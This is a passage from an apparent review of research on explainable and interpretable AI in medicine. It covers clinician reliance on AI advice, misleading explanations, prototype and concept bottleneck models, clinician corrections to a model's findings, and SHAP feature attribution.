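| AI wrong: before and after all AI feedback | 59.0% to 49.4% | 68.6% to 64.3% |

This pattern is consistent with radiographers being better at choosing when to follow the AI. But the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and each person judged only three examinations. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding fine fractures.

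The study with the largest difference between junior and senior clinicians also had the least data. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism. It counts the matches to suggest a diagnosis, so a clinician can inspect the basis for its advice line by line.

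When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision in none of four cases, and fully trained clinicians did in four of six. When it was right, the trainees made the right decision in 69% of cases and the trained clinicians in 56%. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that trainees relied on the software too much and that trained clinicians may have been too sceptical of it. But one more correct decision by a trainee when the software was wrong would have raised the trainees' result from 0% to 25%.

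In one of the two cases in which the software was wrong, the researchers had also accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested otherwise. Four of the six clinicians who saw the wrong suggestion made the wrong decision, but so did three of the six who saw the notes without AI, so some of the errors were probably not caused by the software.

### Misleading explanations for 111 medical students

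Medical students early in their training have the least knowledge against which to check an AI's advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to answer diagnostic questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Each group had 37 students, none of whom had begun their main hospital placements, according to Solan (2026) in *Study*, a news report on the trial. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion.

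| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who saw no explanations scored about as well as they would have by guessing among the five options. Because accuracy was already so low, it fell by only 12 points, but the share of all answers matching the promoted error, calculated from the percentages, rose from about 20% to 64%.

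It is harder to understand why correct explanations barely helped, since students who believed whatever they read should have gained from them as well. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to a particular option than the misleading ones did. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial about the trial, connects the result to evidence that ready-made answers lead to shallower learning. That could explain poor recall later, but not why students failed to choose the right option with a correct explanation in front of them.

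Both correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence, even when their answers were wrong. Students were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct. With misleading explanations, they were about equally confident in both, so they could not use their own doubt to judge when to ask for help.

The trial is strong evidence that a plausible argument can mislead novices. It does not show that experience would have protected them, because it had no group of experienced clinicians. It also does not show that the argument persuaded them more than the answer alone would have, because no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

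### Studies in which experience predicted little

In the largest test in radiology, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed how AI affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and radiologists who performed poorly without AI did not consistently gain more from it. The AI's errors strongly influenced the results.

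This does not directly contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues asked who gained from AI overall. A radiologist who resists wrong advice but also rejects good corrections may gain no more than one who accepts both. But the result is evidence against using seniority to decide who can safely work with a model. Years in practice are also an imprecise measure of skill at a particular task. For example, the senior residents outscored their professors on ear images with AI.

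In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists' decisions were closely associated with the AI's suggestions, but their error rates did not differ significantly with experience of mammography or of AI. A pilot can easily miss a moderate difference, so this is weaker evidence than the analysis by Yu and colleagues.

Specialists who distrust AI can still be misled by bad advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and written advice to radiologists and to physicians with less training in reading them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the other physicians did not. Inaccurate advice reduced diagnostic accuracy regardless of its label.

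In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues explained the AI's advice to some physicians by marking the finding on the image. Non-radiologists benefited considerably from the marked advice, and more than radiologists did, since a mark can direct a non-specialist to a finding that a radiologist would see anyway. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether marks in the wrong place would have misled the same physicians.

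## Models that explain by comparison with past cases

Most explanations in the experiments so far were post hoc, so a clinician could study one closely without learning how the model reached its answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead. One type, the prototype model, calculates its answer by comparing the patient with stored past cases, which the clinician can also see.

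### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that users can't fully trust a post hoc explanation or the model it explains. If the explanation matched the model's calculation perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and users don't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

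An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while describing a different calculation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score based on those two factors could produce the same pattern without using race.

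Rudin also shows two almost identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the map for the model's chosen label would not know that an absurd label produces almost the same map.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are generally less accurate, a belief that leads many developers to accept black boxes. When the data are tables of meaningful variables, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies profit less from a model anyone can copy. One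 proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The argument is strongest for engineers looking for faults in a model, since they would have to debug a misleading explanation as well as the model. It is weaker for clinicians, who use imperfect tests every day and might still benefit from an explanation that was right nine times out of ten. A faithful explanation also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice an error. Rudin discusses a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, and writes that an interpretable model or even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps showed that a model was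 relying on bone, and clinicians followed the model anyway.

### How a prototype model calculates its answer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced a network called ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*, and most later prototype models adapt its design. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the model labels a photograph a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head resembles the head of a stored clay-coloured sparrow and its wing bars resemble stored wing bars.

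The network first converts the photograph into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise each small region. It stores its prototypes in the same form. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest matching region from a real training image, so that a user can look at the picture it came from. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the remaining steps. The model measures the distance between each prototype and every region of the new image, and gives closer matches a higher similarity score. It multiplies each score by a weight that links the prototype to a class, such as a species or a diagnosis, and adds up the results for each class. Finally, it converts the totals into probabilities.

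A medical version classifies EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity that intensive care teams use to detect seizures. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), with Rudin as a senior author, describe it in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. The model sorts recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else by comparing the whole 50-second recording with 45 stored ones. Thirty of these are clear examples, five for each of the six categories. The other 15, which each fall between two categories, were included because many real recordings do too.

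In a published example, the model identifies sharp waves that recur regularly on one side of the brain. The screen shows the three most similar stored recordings and what each contributed to the score for that pattern.

| Stored recording | Similarity | Weight | Contribution (similarity × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

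The third recording is the least similar to the patient's, but it contributes the most because it has the largest weight. A clinician judging the match by eye alone would probably not guess this.

The model calculates the score from these numbers, so deleting a stored recording would change the score. In the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, a separate classifier chose the diagnosis, so deleting the similar images would not have changed it. A clinician can still use retrieved images as a reference.

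Even so, the screen shows only three of the 45 comparisons. In Nicolson and colleagues' pregnancy-dating model, four of the 65 prototypes accounted for only 42% of the model's reasoning, on average. Removing small weights and retraining the model raised this to 80%. An explanation can therefore omit a fifth of the calculation, or more than half, even if every number it displays is exact.

### Why the network finds two cases similar

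A prototype model shows which past cases it matched to the patient and how much each one counted, but not why the network rated them as similar. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps of their model are interpretable, and that clinicians must infer how much features such as wave height and spacing affected the similarity.

The features come from an ordinary deep network that summarises each recording as 1,275 numbers, none of which has a medical name. The researchers took its starting weights from SPaRCNet, the black-box model they were trying to improve on. Two recordings might look alike to a clinician because both contain a sharp wave every second, but the network may have matched them on something else, such as electrical noise.

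For the same reason, the shortcut that Rudin describes could go unnoticed in a prototype model. A map of the matching region might reveal that the network matched two X-rays on the word "portable", but if it matched them on a brightness typical of portable machines, the map could cover the lungs and look reasonable. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* addresses this problem by adding another method to explain the prototypes, so users again have an explanation of a network they cannot read.

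Barnett and colleagues tested whether the recordings their network treated as similar were medically similar. For each recording, they found the ten others that the network placed closest to it. On average, 71% of these showed the same pattern, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures the figures were 31% and 23%, so most of the recordings closest to a seizure were not seizures. The boundaries between patterns are not sharp, but a clinician who expects a close match to have the same diagnosis would often be wrong.

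The interpretable model classified recordings at least as well as SPaRCNet in every category, which supports Rudin's view of the trade-off. However, SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second recordings and the new model used 50 seconds, so the extra signal may explain its small lead.

### Eight users and 100 brain-wave recordings

Barnett and colleagues then tested the EEG model with people who might use it when no specialist is available. None of the eight who completed the study was an EEG specialist. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields as distant as dermatology. After basic training, each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Whether they used the AI first or second was random.

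Average accuracy rose from 47% without AI to 71% with it, and all eight users improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Users recognised 45% of seizures without AI and 65% with it. Practice cannot explain most of the gain in accuracy, because users did better with AI even when they started with it. According to the appendix of the preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), the three people who started with AI gained an average of 20 points from it, and the five who started without it gained 27.

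Decisions took an average of 32 seconds with AI and 25 seconds without it. The preprint reports a spread of 39 seconds around the unaided average, so a few very long decisions may have distorted the comparison.

Barnett and colleagues credit the interpretable design with making the collaboration effective, but their study had no arm in which users saw only the AI's diagnosis, which might have produced the same gain. Users also saw much less of the model's reasoning than the full system can display. Their screen showed one comparable stored recording and a bar chart of the probabilities, but not the similarities, weights or contributions. Users could not have distinguished this from a black-box model shown with a similar case. One user commented that the AI seemed to struggle most with finding comparable recordings.

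The choice of recordings probably helped too. The researchers selected recordings on which experts largely agreed, whereas in the full collection two experts agreed only 52% of the time. Clear recordings are easier for a model to classify and more likely to have a good match among the prototypes. The study therefore provides little evidence about ambiguous recordings, which the 15 in-between prototypes were meant to handle and with which a non-specialist most needs help.

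It also can't show whether users caught the model's mistakes. The appendix breaks down accuracy by user and by type of pattern, but neither it nor the article separates the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. They also don't give the model's own score on the 100 recordings, so users might have done better by copying every answer. Users agreed with one another 62% of the time with AI, up from 47% without it, an increase that would be expected if they had all followed the same advice.

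### Ten clinicians estimating fetal age

Nicolson and colleagues made the missing comparison in a three-stage study of pregnancy dating. Ten clinicians each dated 65 ultrasound images at every stage, with at least a day between stages.

| | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
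| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate alone reduced the error by 7.8 days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. The published individual changes imply a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's added effect of about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanation always came last, so practice may have contributed to this small gain.

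The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better by accepting all its estimates. The main problem was under-reliance, which the explanations did not solve. In the final stage, clinicians ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one.

The rise in appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2% was not significant either. The measure also does not account for how far the clinician moved or whether the final answer was better. Suppose a sonographer estimates 27 weeks, the model estimates 30 and the sonographer settles on 28. If the true age is 28, the final answer is correct but counts as over-reliance, because the model was further off than the sonographer's first estimate. The same answer would count as appropriate reliance if the true age were 31, even though it would be three weeks off.

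The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. Errors fell for six clinicians and rose for four, although for two of the ten the change was less than half a day. The two largest decreases in error were both 7.1 days, and the two largest increases were 4.4 and 4.6 days.

Some of these changes had little to do with inspecting the model's reasoning. One of the two clinicians who improved most gave estimates within the model's age range for 49% of images before explanations appeared and 98% afterwards. The explanations seem to have persuaded this person to follow a model that was usually better. One of those who worsened most fell from 97% to 69%, and reported losing interest in the algorithm and no longer revealing its predictions. Even an accurate explanation does harm if it puts a clinician off a good model.

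Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). This gives more reason to trust self-reports than most earlier evidence does, but it comes from ten people. Age, experience, attitude to AI and anything else the researchers recorded beforehand did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use them to decide who should see explanations.

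Participants' comments suggest why faithful explanations confused some of them. One could not understand why scans from completely different stages of pregnancy appeared. The researchers had let each prototype count towards several ages because fetuses of different ages share useful features, so the puzzling matches may have accurately shown the model's calculation. Another participant complained that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring structures such as the head, and none of the ten had used heat maps before. Estimating age by eye was also new to them, so the explanations might have helped them more in a task they knew well.

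### An interpretable model for eye screening

A third study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tested ophthalmologists on a task closer to their normal work and included an advice-only arm. The researchers built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The model divides a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches, scores each separately for signs of disease and averages the scores, without using past cases. The map of patch scores is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a post hoc heat map. Other interpretable models first identify named findings, which a clinician may be able to correct.

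Ophthalmologists had also marked damage in 94% of the regions that the model marked as most suspicious, compared with 66% for a common post hoc method applied to a black-box model. But the interpretable model missed more diseased eyes on the main test set, 29% compared with 24% for the black box. Across ten other collections of images, each model was more accurate on five.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, judged 60 photographs in each condition. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 75% of them. In the condition with explanations, the doctors also saw boxes around up to 12 suspicious regions.

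| | Unaided | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Again, most of the gain came from the advice. Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise mild disease, where accuracy improved significantly over unaided reading only when readers saw explanations. But the direct comparison between advice with and without explanations was not significant (p = 0.13), so this result is weaker than it sounds. The 11.6-point difference is still large enough to justify a bigger study, especially since small lesions are easy to overlook and a box shows an expert exactly where to check.

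The clearest effect was on speed. Readers were about a quarter faster with explanations than with advice alone. They were also faster when the model was wrong, with no detectable change in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model's errors did not harm decisions, but 90 judgements per condition are too few to rule out a ten-point fall in accuracy.

A faithful explanation may still not help a reader catch a mistake. Two clinicians examined 30 healthy eyes that the model had confidently labelled as diseased. The boxes usually contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Checking the explanation would not have exposed the error, as with the mole that the classifier in Xu and colleagues' experiment wrongly labelled as melanoma.

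## Models whose intermediate findings a clinician can correct

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named findings from the image, such as a bone spur, and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. If the clinician changes a finding, the software recalculates the diagnosis. Clinicians can therefore override the model's reasoning directly, whereas with a prototype model they can reject the final answer but cannot correct the faulty comparison behind it.

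### How a correction changes the diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as two functions. The first turns an image x into findings, c = g(x), and the second turns the findings into a diagnosis, y = f(c). The findings form a bottleneck because the second function never receives the image. To train such a model, developers need images that experts have labelled with every finding as well as the diagnosis.

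The invented model below estimates whether a lung nodule is cancer. It multiplies each estimated finding by a weight, adds the results and a constant of −2.5 to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| | Weight | Model's estimate | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky margin | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Lobed outline | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
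| Uneven density | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Score | | | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Probability of cancer | | | 65% | 23% |

If a radiologist sees that the apparent spikes are a blood vessel passing behind the nodule and sets the first finding to 0, the probability falls from 65% to 23%. The radiologist can also use the same control to check, for example, whether the model would still suggest cancer if the margin were smooth.

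The first function is still an ordinary deep network, so the radiologist can't see why it reported a spiky margin. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, cite earlier work suggesting that such estimates are often not based on meaningful parts of the image. But a radiologist who can see that the margin is smooth can correct the finding without knowing why the network got it wrong.

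### The first demonstration, on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from a US research collection by first estimating ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, these "bottleneck" models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so estimating the findings first did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced two of the ten estimates with the values radiologists had recorded, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

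This task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the severity grade, so correct findings nearly determine the right grade. Correct findings would not come as close to determining the diagnosis for a cancer that only a biopsy can confirm.

Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, and networks of this type grade knees about as well as one radiologist. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that a radiologist and a bottleneck model together might outperform either alone (complementarity). They say that showing this would require careful studies with people.

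They also tested whether a bottleneck discourages shortcuts like the one in the age-detecting X-ray model. They pasted birds onto backgrounds that were matched to species during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Requiring a model to identify findings such as wing colour first reduced its reliance on backgrounds but fell far short of eliminating it.

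### Corrections from an answer key

The corrections to the knee X-rays came from the dataset's labels, and most later tests use the same procedure. It simulates a clinician who always knows which findings are wrong and never makes a mistake.

Even with this ideal clinician, the benefit varies greatly. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) measured it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it. Correcting the findings raised AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for breast calcifications and only 0.011 for breast masses. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 findings in a skin disease model raised its accuracy by 8.8 percentage points to 82.8%. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, replacing every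 finding with its true value improved accuracy on all the skin datasets tested.

*NeRD* (2026) includes an experiment headed "Clinician Intervention", although no clinician took part. Its model writes a rationale listing the findings for a skin lesion. The researchers replaced the wrong statements with true ones and had the model diagnose again from the corrected text. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case in 73 cases.

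The researchers chose the 73 cases because the model had got both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. They compare this to a clinic in which doctors review only flagged, high-risk cases, but a clinic has no way to flag exactly the cases the model got wrong. The selection also meant that no correction could make a right diagnosis wrong. Even so, the corrections fixed about 20 of the 73 diagnoses if the test set had 395 images, a size that fits the percentages. The model remained wrong in the other 53 or so after receiving the correct findings.

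Correcting a model's intermediate findings in every case makes some right answers wrong, even when all the corrections are true. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested true corrections on everyday photographs and raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. On photographs of birds, they fixed 60.67% of the wrong answers but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong, or about one right answer lost for every two fixed.

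### A study with eight eye doctors

Studies in which clinicians do the correcting are very rare. The closest is *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, in which Wu, Liu and colleagues built a model that distinguishes three tumours of the choroid, a layer at the back of the eye, and designed it to take feedback from experts. GPT-4 extracted the findings from the medical reports of 97 patients, and two senior ophthalmologists revised them into a list of 103. The model was about as accurate as a black-box version, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91.0% and 89.2% respectively.

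Two senior ophthalmologists and six residents diagnosed patients with and without the model, two months apart. They saw the ten findings that the model rated most strongly when they used it. Accuracy among the less experienced doctors rose by 42%, according to the article's published version (2025).

This is a large gain, but it does not show what corrections contribute, because the list of findings alone may remind a resident what to look for in a rare disease. To isolate the effect of corrections, a study would need one group that could edit the findings and another that could only read them.

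Tests that take corrections from an answer key probably overstate what a clinician would achieve, because a real clinician has to notice the error first. A real clinician can also anchor on the model's output, such as "spiky margin, 90%", which a simulated one does not. A doctor could even adjust the findings until the model returned the diagnosis they already favoured, and a test that uses an answer key would not detect this.

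### Missing findings and hidden information

A clinician can correct only the findings on the list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) examined this limit in *Measuring What Matters*, where a model had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers had written the rule that determined each robot's type, so they knew exactly which findings mattered.

An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with the correct list of findings scored 84.5% before corrections and 92.0% after every finding was corrected. The researchers then used a list that omitted four of the ten foot shapes, as annotators might if they had seen only a limited sample. With every listed finding corrected, the model reached only 85.7%. It was right on 92% of the robots with a listed foot shape and 77% of the others. The medical equivalent would be a rare sign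 that nobody had thought to include. A radiologist who saw it could not enter it in the model and could only override the final diagnosis.

Developers often give the second function additional information from the image to make up for missing findings. This raises accuracy but makes corrections less effective. In the nodule example, the radiologist could set the spiky margin to 0, but the additional information could still reflect the supposed spikes and keep the probability high.

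The estimates for each finding can also carry other information to the diagnosis, which researchers call leakage. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 both mean that a spiky margin is probably present, but during training the network can learn to use the difference between them to pass on something else, such as the patient's apparent age. When a clinician replaces the estimate with a 0 or 1, the correction removes this hidden information as well as the error.

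Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage by rounding the model's estimate of each finding to yes or no, which left the meaning of every finding unchanged. If the model used only the findings, its accuracy should hardly have changed. In models whose findings came from automated methods instead of human annotators, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers entered the true values. One model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to guessing, after they corrected every finding. They saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

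This matters for medicine because expert labels are expensive and automated ones are tempting. The rounding test needs no new labels for the findings, so a hospital could run it before letting clinicians edit anything. Galliamov and colleagues instead try to prevent leakage during training by penalising findings that carry more information about the image than necessary. They report less leakage and more dependable corrections, but they tested the method on photographs of animals and objects.

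### Correcting some findings but not others

A busy clinician will usually correct one or two findings and leave the rest, and an accurate correction can then make the diagnosis worse. Suppose the nodule in the example is cancer, with a spiky margin, a smooth outline and uneven density. The model wrongly reports a lobed outline and misses the uneven density, but these mistakes nearly cancel out, so its 65% probability of cancer is reasonable. If the radiologist corrects only the outline, the probability falls to 35%. Correcting the density as well raises it to 57%.

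In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models with an additional route for information. Earlier work had proposed that leakage should be harmless under two conditions. Roughly, the additional route must carry everything relevant that the findings leave out, and the information about each finding must stay in that finding. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still do unlimited damage when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. They also found more harm where the list of findings was less complete. Training a model to perform well when every finding is correct did not reliably protect it when only some were correct, so they added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse.

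The penalty reduces measured harm, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) question that measure in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They repeated the experiment on photographs of birds with 80 different sets of findings. With the penalty, the share of correction sequences that made predictions worse at any point fell by 39.5 percentage points. But in all 80 sets, the model also gave the correct species a slightly lower probability before, during and after correction. The measure compares corrected predictions with the uncorrected one, so a model with worse initial predictions can appear safer to correct.

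A model can also appear safer because it responds less to the clinician. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods on breast ultrasound images, one preparing the model for the average correction and the other for the worst one. Two experienced readers had labelled the findings in the images, and a third settled disagreements. When both models started from the same prediction, corrections did less harm to the model trained for the worst correction, but it lost more of their benefit in all 21 comparisons, and about twice as much in the three where training and test images came from the same source. The comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be. The models were also poor at identifying findings. On one of the three image collections, always naming the most common value would have been more accurate for every type of finding.

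Related findings cause a similar difficulty. An irregular shape and a spiky margin often occur together, so a radiologist's correction to the first is a reason to doubt the second. A basic bottleneck model does not update the second estimate. Some newer models pass a correction on to related findings, although this could also change a finding that the clinician had checked and left alone. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, link related findings earlier, when the model estimates them. They developed the method for ultrasound images of placentas that have grown too deeply into the womb.

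A single correction may also have little effect when findings overlap. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* describes a model that classifies growths in the bowel. Setting any one finding to zero changed the model's overall F1 score of 93.79% by less than one point. The researchers compare this to the way endoscopists weigh several features together. Relying on several findings protects the diagnosis from one mistaken finding, but it also means that correcting the decisive error might barely change the diagnosis. Results for individual patients could still change more than the overall score does.

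### When the clinician's correction is wrong

The skin disease model that improved with true corrections got worse when the researchers entered false ones. They present this as evidence that the diagnosis really depends on the findings. This dependence also means that a clinician's mistakes affect the diagnosis.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated expert who was right about each robot's body parts 80% of the time, and with a language model whose overall accuracy was also about 80%.

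| Who corrects | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect corrector | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

*Accuracy of the standard bottleneck model with the correct list of findings*

The simulated expert helped most when allowed only one correction, probably because the model could only guess whether a robot had knees, and an expert who was right 80% of the time improved on that. Further corrections were to findings that the model already estimated well, and the expert's errors began to replace correct answers. With more than one correction allowed, the model scored below the 88% that the ordinary network achieved without help.

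The language model was as accurate as the expert on average, but it too could only guess about knees. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers on that one finding, the benefits swapped as well. A clinician's general skill may therefore matter less than their skill at the findings the diagnostic model gets wrong. If the clinician and the diagnostic model struggle with the same faint signs, corrections will achieve little.

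Patients are much more complex than robots, and questions about medical findings often lack the definite answers that questions about a robot's body parts have. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, experienced radiologists agreed only moderately about whether a finding was present, so two of them might correct the same model in opposite directions.

### Choosing which finding to check

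Checking all 103 findings in the eye tumour model could take longer than making the diagnosis unaided, so several methods select a few findings for the clinician to check. The simplest method, which Koh and colleagues used with their knee model, follows the same order for every patient, starting with the findings whose correction had helped most in earlier cases.

Other methods choose which finding to check separately for each patient. One option is to ask the clinician about the finding the model is least sure of. In the nodule example that is the lobed outline, at 0.8, so the clinician might never look at the spiky margin, which the model got wrong with more confidence. Another option is to ask about the finding that could change the result most. Reversing the spiky margin would take the probability from 65% to 23%, reversing the outline would take it to 35%, and reversing the density to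 82%. This method would start with the spiky margin and leave the density until last, because no answer about density could bring the probability below 50%.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for combinations of findings, since one finding may matter only when another is present. They approximate the model's step from findings to answer with a set of small decision trees, then ask a person to check the combinations that best separate the competing answers. In one photograph, the model had wrongly identified a bird as having long legs, possibly because the bird was standing near water. The method selected two findings to check, including the legs, and the corrected answers led to the right species.

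On the bird photographs with shuffled backgrounds, the tree-based model needed seven checks to match a standard model's performance with 30, but each check could cover up to three findings. Before any corrections, the trees were also less accurate than the model they approximated (75.9% versus 79.8% on ordinary bird photographs). Shen and colleagues have emergency rooms in mind, but they tested the method on birds, news articles and restaurant reviews, and they counted checks instead of timing them.

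More checking does not always save more work. In a second test by Skirzyński and colleagues, models classified completed Sudoku grids as valid or invalid and referred uncertain ones to a person, who could verify some of the 27 rules instead of the whole grid. The researchers measured the work saved as the share of grids the model handled, minus a penalty for these checks. When the grids were clearly legible, every type of model saved more work, on average, when the person checked up to three rules per referred grid. Beyond three, the result depended on the model's design. Three of the four types still could not classify 38% to 49% of the referred grids after the person verified every rule, so much of that checking was wasted.

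## Lists of contributing factors in treatment and risk decisions

A concept bottleneck model has to find a feature such as a bone spur in an image before it can use that feature. Models that work from blood tests, vital signs and medical history start with named measurements, so developers often explain a model's output by listing the measurements that most affected it. A clinician can usually read this list but not edit it. Many of these models recommend a treatment or predict a future event, so the right answer may be unknown when the clinician decides.

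### How software divides a risk score among measurements

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. A widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), applies a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* explains that the software runs the trained model with different sets of inputs and averages what each input adds.

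Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using only blood pressure and lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The software runs the model four times, with these invented results.

| Lactate | Blood pressure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 10% |
| This patient's | Average | 20% |
| Average | This patient's | 14% |
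| This patient's | This patient's | 34% |

The patient's lactate adds 10 percentage points to the risk if the software enters it first (from 10% to 20%) and 20 if it enters it second (from 14% to 34%), an average of 15. Blood pressure adds 4 points if entered first and 14 if entered second, an average of 9. The screen would show "lactate +15, blood pressure +9". These add up to 24 points, the difference between this patient's risk (34%) and the average patient's (10%).

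Of those 24 points, 10 arise only when both measurements are abnormal. The list doesn't show this because SHAP splits the 10 points equally between the two. Some newer methods list combinations separately, and would show 10 points for lactate, 4 for blood pressure and 10 for the combination.

### Why a credited amount is not the effect of a treatment

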